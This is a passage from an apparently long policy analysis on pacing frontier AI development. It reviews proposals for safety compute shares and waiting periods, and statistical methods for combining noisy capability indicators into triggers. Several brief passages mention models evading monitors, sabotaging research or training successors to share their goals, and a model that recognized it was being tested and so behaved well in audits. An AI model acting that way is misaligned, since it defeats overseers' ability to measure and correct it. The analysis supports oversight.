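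The last option, which its proponents consider ideal, is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1% per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would pose a total risk of about 11%. Companies could comply by doing more safety work, slowing down or switching to safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. They could also advance quickly whenever they had strong evidence of safety.

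This ceiling is a threshold, but it might act like a continuous rule. If risk grows with capability, a company near the ceiling has to keep adding safety work gradually to stay under it, even without a formula for the safety share. But assessors would have to be very precise to tell a risk of 0.9% a month from one of 1.1%. Lifland and colleagues concede that such assessments are subjective, which makes the rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse.

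### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on limits for their most powerful models, using perplexity and other measurements. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), an industry standard would specify a first limit and what developers must achieve before exceeding it. For instance, they might have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehavior in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

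*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki does not name the first limit or a starting date. OpenAI did publish its own figures for pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, which would require a further drop about half as large as the one since GPT-3.5.

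The argument for using loss as an input is that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so falling loss can warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Those who favor a halt argue that the same progress makes current ways of checking models less reliable, so developers should resume only when they understand their models better, however long that takes. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with a similar appeal on November 30. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to agree on limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

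This would be a multi-step rule that stops a company at each threshold. It governs the pace but doesn't set a safety share. Still, a company stopped at a threshold could continue only after somebody made progress in overseeing AI, so it would have a strong reason to shift researchers to that problem. It might instead wait for a competitor to solve it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that a limit on pretraining leaves *post-training* unrestricted. This later stage turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, and it can add a great deal of capability. He adds that companies would keep accumulating better algorithms, which is the same overhang Lifland describes, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. The objection about evidence applies to any rule that ends a halt only on proof of safety, including a strict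 version of the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling. Stein-Perlman would prefer a cap on research compute, with delays in deployment as second choice.

Davidmanheim agrees that a rule about pretraining alone is not enough, and would first stop all training until developers agree on rules. In reply to criticism of the metric, several people at OpenAI said the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

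### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. The essay outlines legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

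Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities work, and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule is unconditional, since the wait is the same however capable the model is. It appears to let safety researchers use the new model from the first day, so it could make safety research more productive for a few weeks without changing safety's share of compute.

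Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model the company has already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In the first part of the essay, Amodei hoped pacing would gain an extra year or two. If the estimates are comparable, Larsen and Dean's cap would delay superintelligence about three times as long as the 60-day wait.

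The AI Futures Project's third option would make companies wait much longer before using a model for AI R&D, perhaps until nine months after it finished training. This would slow the takeoff and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either this rule or the compute minimums, but not both.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which moved staff into safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 people are making the switch. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems through the extra effort. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and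 security progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay is an example of quasi-conditional pacing, and it raised safety's share of labor, at least if safety is defined broadly. A count of alignment research alone would leave out much of the security work.

### The companies' own frameworks

AI companies already have conditional rules in their safety frameworks. As Painter (2025) describes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a company names levels of dangerous capability in advance, along with the stronger security or safety measures it will adopt when its models reach them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count the ability to do AI research as a dangerous capability.

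The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. The lower one is reached when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, and reaching it triggers stricter security. The upper one is reached when AI research is fully automated, or when developing a new generation of models consistently takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that point OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

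The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and another for a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. In response, the company would tighten protection against theft of the model and review the evidence that the risks are manageable. Similarly, under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to strengthen security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic's newer threshold is a doubling of the rate of capability progress.

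None of these thresholds sets a safety share. They trigger safeguards, and OpenAI's upper threshold also stops development, which affects the pace. Building the safeguards takes some labor and compute, but a company could comply fully while safety's share of its research fell. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the details may have changed since 2025. Outside its framework, Anthropic has said that it would expect its compute allocation to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, but this forecast doesn't commit it to anything.

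### What a continuous version would need

| Proposal | Input | Response | Shape | Sets the safety share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, compute minimums | Capability measurements | At least 25% of compute for safety and 70% for customers | Minimums that the government adjusts | Yes |
| ptd | ECI | 25% of compute for safety by 205 | Step, then further increases | Yes |
| Larsen and Dean | None | At most 15% of compute for capability research | Constant | No |
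| IFP | Risky kinds of automated research | Move resources to safety or diffusion | Step without numbers | Only if the company chooses safety |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Stop until oversight improves | Series of stops | No |
| Amodei | Completion of a new model | Wait 14 days, or 60 to 90 by law | Constant | No |

ptd's proposal needs only a starting point to become a continuous rule. Suppose a company gives 4% of all its compute to safety at an ECI of 169, like Larsen and Dean's ordinary company, and has to reach 25% at 205. A straight line between those points adds a little under 0.6 percentage points for each point of the index. At 187, the halfway point, the company would give 14.5%, while a company following the literal commitment could still give 4%. If the line kept the same slope beyond 205, the share would be about 28% at 210.

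Agreement on the straight line might be hard to get, because a company would have to start shifting compute to safety at 170, while a commitment for 205 requires nothing until the index gets close. People who doubt that AI will ever reach 205 can sign the second without expecting to act on it, which is the kind of compromise IFP has in mind. For the same reason, their commitment may be less reliable. If the index does approach 205, a company that never expected to act will have to find 21% of its compute in a short time, and it may prefer to dispute the measurement. A company on the straight line would already have made more than half of the increase by 190, so it would have less to gain from a dispute.

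## Combining several noisy indicators into one reading

To apply the rules described so far, a company needs a single reading, which it has to produce from measurements that contain errors and often conflict. Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of the extent and effects of automation in AI research. They conclude that no one measure is enough, but that different measures can make up for each other's weaknesses. How well this works depends on how the company combines them and whether their errors have the same causes.

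### Four candidate indicators

Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress.

Anthropic runs its own version of the index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anyone who commits to act at an ECI of 205 therefore has to specify which version they mean, and should also specify whether unreleased models count. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version in November 2026, and its best released model scored 179.4.

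METR defines a model's time horizon as how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It first estimated that this horizon doubles about every seven months, but newer data shortened the estimate to about three and a half months. The horizon would grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and more than tenfold at the second.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare themselves on pretraining loss. OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models and come from one fixed sample of the company's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the sample is small and that loss also varies with the training data and the *tokenizer*, the program that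 cuts text into the pieces a model processes. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures correct for this. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they use different data and units, as with Anthropic's 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The share of research that AI does is the most direct sign of research speeding itself up. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give it at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. It is also the most subjective of the four indicators, since Anthropic's figure of 26% relies on Claude's own grading. The share can also rise because managers delegate more, even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

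### Where the indicators conflict

Loss does not measure what a model gains from *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training that rewards it for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this as a drawback of using loss as a limit on development. The figures below show OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and come from Kaplan's post as reported by 机器之心.

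| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On loss alone, GPT-4.5 would rank as the most dangerous of the four, and o3 would hardly differ from GPT-4o. Loss also misses differences among Anthropic's own models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is therefore a reason for alarm, though models with a high loss may also be dangerous.

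Even when both measures improve, the ratio between their changes varies. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's November internal model, loss fell by 0.012 and the score rose by 6.9 points. The score rose roughly four times as much per unit of loss in the first case as in the second.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, then fitted a linear formula to predict the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date. With loss held fixed, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast,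 with an interval from 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other data, which makes OpenAI's use of code less of a worry.

A company that tracked only loss would therefore miss about half the progress, if the estimate carries over to closed models. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, particularly if a limit on loss pushed companies to put more effort into later training. The company could add 7 points a year to the score implied by its loss, but this correction would have been far too small to account for the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which came out less than a year apart.

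Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's account of the same analysis, the ECI did not speed up to match.

The capability scores also conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Both could be right. If the frontier's rate of progress had doubled in April, when the first Mythos model appeared, the best model in August would have been only about 5.5 points above the old trend, which is less than the width of the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score. Several models together would give a clearer picture than one, but few are released in four months. A company that waits for the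 public index to confirm an acceleration could easily respond half a year late.

### Counting alarms

The simplest way to combine indicators is to give each one a threshold and count how many have crossed their thresholds. The company can then raise its safety share when any one indicator has crossed, when a majority have, or only when all have.

Suppose there are three indicators whose errors are independent. Each gives a false alarm 10% of the time when danger is not near and misses the danger 30% of the time when it is near. Under the "any" method, the company avoids a false alarm only if all three indicators stay below their thresholds, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so false alarms occur 27.1% of the time. The company misses the danger only if all three indicators miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

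The last two columns of the table drop the assumption of independence. In these columns, the three indicators are independent half the time, and the other half they all give the same answer, as if they were a single indicator.

| Method | False alarms, independent | Missed alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared | Missed alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
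| Any of three | 27.1% | 2.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 6% | 26% |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 5% | 48% |

With independent errors, "two of three" gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed alarms than a single indicator. "Any" and "all" each reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the choice between them depends on how much harm each error does. Shared errors remove much of the benefit of having several indicators. They make the "any" method miss the danger six times as often as independent errors do, which is a serious problem for a company that chose it to avoid missed alarms.

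How to combine indicators also depends on what they measure. Chan and colleagues would be concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI-produced research. Either change alone could be fairly harmless, since the company might be relying more on systems that work well, or finding more defects in work that matters little. The danger lies in the combination, so it makes sense to require both changes before responding. If each indicator tracks a separate danger, such as skill at hacking or at hiding misbehavior, the company should respond to any one of them.

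Counting crossed thresholds lets each indicator keep its own units. A company can set one threshold in ECI points, another in hours of human work and a third as a percentage of research, without deciding how many ECI points an hour is worth.

### Averages and shared errors

A weighted average does need a common scale. Once the company has converted its indicators, the reading is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

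where the x's are the indicators and the weights, w, add up to 1. If the indicators measure the same thing with independent errors, the most accurate average weights each by one over the square of its error. An indicator with an error of 5 points should then count four times as much as one with an error of 10. Equal weights would give that pair a combined error of 5.6, worse than using the better indicator alone, while the right weights give 4.5.

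For n equally accurate indicators with equal weights, the error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n),

where σ is the error of each indicator and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Four indicators with an error of 5 points give an average with an error of 2.5 if they are independent. If the correlation is 0.5, the error is about 4.0. However many such indicators the company adds, the error never falls below 3.5.

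Such correlations are likely because the indicators often draw on the same kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. If AI has improved less at other tasks, all three overstate its general progress. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained for those conditions, but also notes that the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, too little to be confident that there was no change.

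A company should therefore look for indicators that go wrong for different reasons, even if they are less accurate. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, adding a fifth indicator of the same kind reduces the error of the average only from 4.0 to 3.9. Adding one with a larger error of 8 that is independent of the other errors would reduce it to 3.5 with the right weights.

### A common factor

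The ECI estimates each model's general ability as a *common factor*, a single hidden quantity that explains why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. In the version that Epoch AI used for its math index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and sharpness values that together best match all the results.

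Suppose an easy question has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with a = 1. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of getting the easy question right and a 27% chance of getting the hard one right. If its ability rises to 3, the chances become 95% and 50%. The same improvement adds 7 percentage points on one question and 23 on the other, so a plain average of benchmark scores would depend heavily on the mix of questions, while the common factor accounts for their difficulty.

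*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests a related measure, the first principal component of benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. The paper uses it as an intermediate step in forecasting how well AI agents will perform. A rule for the safety share needs a similar forecast.

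The weights in a common factor come from the data, so companies have less room to argue about them. But the method gives most weight to what the benchmarks have in common, so the factor would hardly move if a model became much better at evading its monitors and improved at nothing else. The scale is also partly a convention. Epoch AI fixed its math index by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the spacing between other scores depends on the assumed curve. A linear rule based on such an index assumes that each point brings danger closer by the same amount, and the benchmarks can't show whether that is true.

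### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating starts with a probability that danger is near and revises it as evidence comes in. In the three-indicator example, an alarm is seven times as likely when danger is near (70%) as when it is not (10%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 7. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by 30%/90%, or one third.

If the company starts at a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the probability becomes 0.4% with no alarms, 8% with one, 64% with two and 97% with three. A single alarm slightly lowers the probability because the two quiet indicators outweigh it. In the earlier example where the best safety share is the square of this probability, with a floor of 5% and a ceiling of 25%, the company would stay at the floor with one alarm or none and go to the ceiling with two or more, just as it would under a majority vote.

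The result depends heavily on the starting probability, though. A company that began at 2% would reach only 25% after two alarms, and its safety share would be about 6%. Shared errors also weaken the evidence. If the indicators give the same answer half the time, as in the table, three alarms raise a 10% probability to only about 53%, so a company that treated the indicators as independent would be far too confident.

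The company can also use the measured values directly instead of converting them into alarms. Suppose past growth implies an index of 165 this month, the new measurement is 175, and each has an error of 5 points. Averaging the two gives a best estimate of 170, with an error of 3.5 points. Including the forecast makes the reading steadier, but the company is slower to notice a real change. In the spring of 2026, a forecast based on OpenAI's earlier trend would have shifted each new estimate of loss toward a rate of progress seven times too slow.

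Bayesian updating makes the best use of the evidence if the company knows each indicator's error rates, but nobody has seen an AI system reach the danger level, so there are no past cases from which to estimate them. The company lacks the same data when it chooses thresholds for counting alarms. Once the thresholds are set, though, anyone can check the count, while people could argue every month about the assumptions behind a probability.

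### Matching the method to the rule

Counting alarms suits a step rule because a count can take only a few values. Three indicators give four possible counts, enough for a rule with up to three steps. But the count ignores how far each indicator is from its threshold, so a continuous rule would have nothing to respond to between alarms. An average keeps that information, and a small change in any one indicator changes the safety share only slightly.

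If the indicators share a scale and a threshold, each way of counting also has a continuous version. The "any" rule is met when the highest indicator has crossed the threshold, "all" when the lowest has, and "two of three" when the median has. A company that wants the robustness of a majority vote in a gradual rule can use the median as its reading. With three independent indicators that each have an error of 5 points, the median has an error of about 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the average, but a single broken indicator can't move the median far.

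The choice of method can change the reading considerably. As multiples of the earlier rate of progress, recent estimates are about 7 from OpenAI's loss, 2 from METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and 1 from Epoch AI's index as of August. The table uses the gradual rule from the beginning, which sets the safety share at 6% for a reading of 1 and adds 8 percentage points per unit, up to 30%.

| Reading | Value | Safety share |
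|---|---|---|
| Highest | 7 | 30% |
| Average | 3.3 | 25% |
| Median | 2 | 14% |
| Lowest | 1 | 6% |

These figures describe different companies and periods, so they are not a sound basis for setting an actual safety share. They suggest that companies would need to agree on the method before seeing the numbers, because almost any safety share is defensible afterwards.

An average is a poor choice when only one indicator shows danger. Suppose three of four indicators read 150 and the fourth, a test of whether models can evade their monitors, reads 200, the danger level. The average is 162.5, so a linear rule that rises from 5% at 160 to 25% at 200 would set the safety share at about 6%, when it should be 25% if the fourth indicator is accurate.

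Averaging different kinds of indicators can cancel a warning. 机器之心 describes an automated audit of four Claude models in which scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the underlying models became stronger. In an average of behavior and capability, the better behavior would offset the greater capability. But Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognizing that it was being tested, which may be part of why it behaved well.

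One remedy is to investigate whenever an indicator is far above the average, and to use that indicator as the reading until the company can explain the gap. With four independent indicators and errors of 5 points, one of them would exceed the average by 15 points by chance only about once in a thousand readings. Another remedy is to always use the highest indicator. If all four measure the same thing, this overstates the true value by about 5 points on average, which in the example makes the company respond a month early. Responding early does little harm if the indicators are sound, but a faulty one could keep the safety share at its ceiling for years.

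Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss has three parts: a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Within each part, a company could average indicators that measure roughly the same thing, then respond to whichever part gives the highest result. Averaging reduces ordinary measurement error, and responding to the highest result prevents a reassuring capability score from offsetting a worrying result on monitoring.

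### Saturated and missing indicators

A benchmark becomes *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that further progress doesn't show. The maximum can be below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, which left room for about 3 more points rather than 10.

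For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI corrects for both the ceiling and lucky guesses by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the distance between the guessing rate and the ceiling. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, this turns GPT-4.1's 90.2% into about 96%. The correction shows how close the benchmark is to saturation, but it can't restore information about models that have already reached the ceiling.

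A saturated indicator holds down an average. If one of four indicators is stuck at 160 when the true level reaches 200, the average is 190, and the linear rule requires 20% instead of 25%. The average reaches 200 almost three months late. If the indicator is stuck below its threshold, the "all" method can never raise the safety share again, and "two of three" needs both of the other indicators to give an alarm, which raises missed alarms from 21.6% to 51%. The "any" method is affected least, because any of the other indicators can still trigger it.

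A company should treat a saturated score as a minimum for the true level and leave it out of the average once the other indicators have passed it. Before that happens, it should introduce a harder test and run both tests on the same models for a while, so that the switch doesn't make the reading jump.

A common factor can handle missing indicators more easily than a simple average can. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the ECI can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmark results are available, although the estimate is less certain when there are fewer of them. With a simple average, leaving out an indicator can by itself change the reading. If four indicators stand at 170, 170, 170 and 190, the average is 175, but it falls to 170 if the company doesn't measure the last one.

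The safest convention is that missing data can never lower the reading. Until it had a new measurement, the company would carry the old value forward and add the growth it would normally expect. Under a voting method, it could count an indicator as an alarm if the indicator had gone unmeasured for more than, say, two months. This would cause some false alarms, but the company could end them by taking the overdue measurements.

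## False alarms, missed alarms and where to set the trigger

Any reading a company builds will sometimes be wrong. If it is too high, the company may raise its safety share while danger is still far off, which is a false alarm. If it is too low, the company may leave the share alone when danger is near, which is a missed alarm. A lower threshold makes missed alarms rarer and false alarms more common, so the company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a missed one.

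### Hits against false alarms

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. The running example has a measurement error of 5 points. In it, danger counts as near when the true index is 160, eight months before it reaches 200, and as not near when the true index is 150. A *hit* is an alarm when danger is near.

| Threshold | False alarms (true index 150) | Hits (true index 160) |
|---|---|---|
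| 150 | 50% | 98% |
| 155 | 16% | 84% |
| 160 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 165 | 0.1% | 16% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. A useless indicator gives a straight diagonal line, with the two rates equal at every threshold. The better the indicator, the more the curve bends toward the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero.

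Moving the threshold only picks a different point on the same curve. To get more hits without more false alarms, the company needs a better measurement. If it halved the error to 2.5 points, a threshold of 155 would give 98% hits and 2.3% false alarms. Swets, Dawes and Monahan separate the two tasks in the same way in *Better Decisions through Science*. They describe one method for making a diagnosis more accurate and another for finding true cases without too many false alarms.

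### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the company's probability that danger is near, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed one. If the company raises its share, its expected loss is (1 − p)·C_F. If it waits, its expected loss is p·C_M. It should raise the share when waiting has the larger expected loss, which happens when

p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a false alarm and a missed alarm are equally bad, the threshold for the trigger is a 50% probability that the alarm is warranted. If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

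Doctors and patients often make this kind of choice. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* uses the formula in reverse to infer that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* reports that many physicians would treat a suspected blood clot in the lung at a probability of only 5 to 10% if the patient couldn't have the definitive test. By the same formula, they consider a miss 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

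The bar is a probability, so the reading that corresponds to it depends on what the company believed beforehand. Suppose the true index can only be 150 or 160. A reading of x then multiplies the odds of 160 by e^(0.4(x − 155)). If the company initially gives 160 a 10% probability, the 4.8% bar corresponds to a reading of 153, and a threshold there would produce 92% hits and 27% false alarms. A 50% bar would correspond to a reading of about 160.5. A company that starts at 10% and sets its threshold at 160 is therefore treating a miss as only about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The same threshold would make more sense for a company that starts at 1%, for which the 4.8% bar corresponds to a reading of 159.

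### What the two errors cost

The false alarm in the example moves 20 percentage points of research compute from capabilities to safety. Capability progress slows by about 10% under Greenblatt's formula, with labor held fixed, so a false alarm that lasts six months sets the company back about 18 days. If research takes two thirds of the company's compute, the diverted compute is worth more than $1 billion a quarter at Anthropic's rate of spending. The company doesn't lose all of that value, because the safety research may be useful later, but interrupting and restarting projects adds to the loss.

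The loss from a missed alarm, C_M, is easy to exaggerate because it is only the harm that the extra safety work would have prevented, which may be a small part of the harm that follows. If the larger safety share would cut the probability of a disaster from 10% to 8%, C_M is 2% of the harm from the disaster, minus the cost of the safety work. That may still be enormous. But someone who thinks safety research does little good should set a higher trigger threshold than someone who thinks it works, even if they agree on how bad the disaster would be.

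False alarms can also cause later misses, because people stop believing the signal. Let k be the probability that a false alarm now will lead the company to ignore a real one later. This adds k·C_M to the cost of a false alarm, and the bar becomes

p > (C_F + k·C_M)/(C_F + (1 + k)·C_M).

Setting k at 5% raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1% when a miss is 20 times as harmful, and from 0.1% to 4.9% when it is 1,000 times as harmful. As C_M grows, the threshold falls toward k/(1 + k), which is 4.8% here, but never below it. So a company that worries about its credibility can't justify acting on a tiny probability just because the disaster would be large.

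Nobody knows what k is for an AI company. It is probably lower for a gradual rule, because an unnecessary rise of a point or two is not very embarrassing.

### The two rules in the running example

The step rule triggers at 160. The chance of a false alarm is 2.3% in month 0, when the true index is 150, and 16% in month 1, when the true index is 155. The chance of at least one false alarm over the two readings is about 18%. The rule has a 41% chance of first triggering in month 2, when it should. It has a 35% chance of first triggering a month late and a 6% chance of first triggering two months late. Longer delays are very unlikely.

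These errors are mild because the index keeps growing, so a false alarm only makes the company act a month or two early. But if the index stalled at 155, the company would have a 16% chance of a false alarm each month and an 87% chance of at least one within a year.

Under the linear rule, a reading that is 5 points too high raises the share by at most 2.5 percentage points. In months 0 and 1, such an error usually has no effect, because the share doesn't move until the reading exceeds 160. A *point-month* is one percentage point of the share for one month. In those two months, measurement error adds an average of 3.6 point-months of unneeded safety work under the step rule and about 0.2 under the linear rule.

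But once the true index is above 170, the step rule almost never gives the wrong share, while the linear rule is off by about 2 percentage points in a typical month until the index nears 200. Over months 0 to 10, the absolute errors in the share total 17 point-months on average under the step rule and 16 under the linear rule.

The totals are close because every rule that climbs from 5% to 25% without falling has the same average total error if the index grows steadily and the company measures it often. A steeper rule makes larger errors, but for a shorter time.

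A gradual rule is therefore better only if one large error does more harm than many small ones, which is the case when returns diminish. If the harm grows with the square of the error, measurement error does about seven times as much harm under the step rule as under the linear rule. If returns are constant, the harm is proportional to the error, and the linear rule handles measurement error almost no better than the step rule.

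The linear rule also responds weakly to a sudden, real jump. Suppose a new training method takes the true index from 155 to 175 in a single month. The step rule almost certainly raises the safety share to 25%, but the linear rule raises it to only 12.5%, with five months left at the old rate of growth and fewer if the new method has sped up growth. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that jumps of this size are realistic.

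A company could deal with this by adding a hard trigger for surprises to the linear rule. If the forecast for the month is accurate, measurement error will push a reading 15 points above it only about once in 700 months. A gap that large is good evidence that something has changed or the test is broken, and either is worth investigating immediately.

### Averaging over time

The simplest way to reduce measurement error is to average several monthly readings. Averaging three cuts the error from 5 points to 2.9, if the errors are independent. But the three readings are a month old on average, so while the index rises 5 points a month, their average is 5 points too low. Under the linear rule, averaging cuts the typical random error in the safety share from 2.5 percentage points to 1.4, but it also makes the share 2.5 points too low throughout the rise.

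The company could lower its step threshold from 160 to 155 to make up for the lag. But if the index then stalled at 150, the chance of a false alarm in a given month would be 4.2%, compared with 2.3% for a single reading and a threshold of 160, because the lower threshold would more than cancel the benefit of the smaller error. A two-month average with a threshold of 157.5 does slightly better than either, with a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. Longer averages are worthwhile only when the index grows slowly compared with its error.

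Another option is to add the expected growth to the older readings before averaging them. This removes the lag as long as growth continues as expected. But if the index stalls, the average will be 5 points too high.

### Accumulating evidence

A plain threshold ignores everything but the latest reading, so a company can see 158, 159 and 158 in successive months and do nothing. *Sequential detection* methods keep a running total of the evidence. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its formula as

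W(new) = the larger of 0 and W(old) + ℓ,

where ℓ is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest observation is after the change than before it. The alarm goes off when W reaches a set level.

The company can use a simple version of this formula to tell an index of 150 from one of 160. Each month it subtracts 155, the midpoint, from the reading and adds the result to a running total. If the total is negative, the company resets it to zero. Suppose the alarm level is 10.

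| Month | Reading | Reading minus 155 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 157 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 153 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 159 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 158 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 159 | 4 | 11 (alarm) |

No single reading reached 160, but three fairly high ones in a row were enough.

The next table compares methods for an index that stays at 150 for a long time and then rises to 160. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

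| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average readings needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 160 | 44 months | 2 |
| One reading above 163.3 | about 260 months | 4 |
| CUSUM with an alarm level of 10 | about 260 months | fewer than 3 |

For the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM detects the change more than a month sooner than a single reading does. Lowering its alarm level shortens the delay further but raises the risk of false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with data whose average rises after observation 500 by a tenth of the standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations after it occurs. An alarm level of 1 would be quicker, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

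When false alarms are already rare, the delay is roughly

ln(average time between false alarms)/D,

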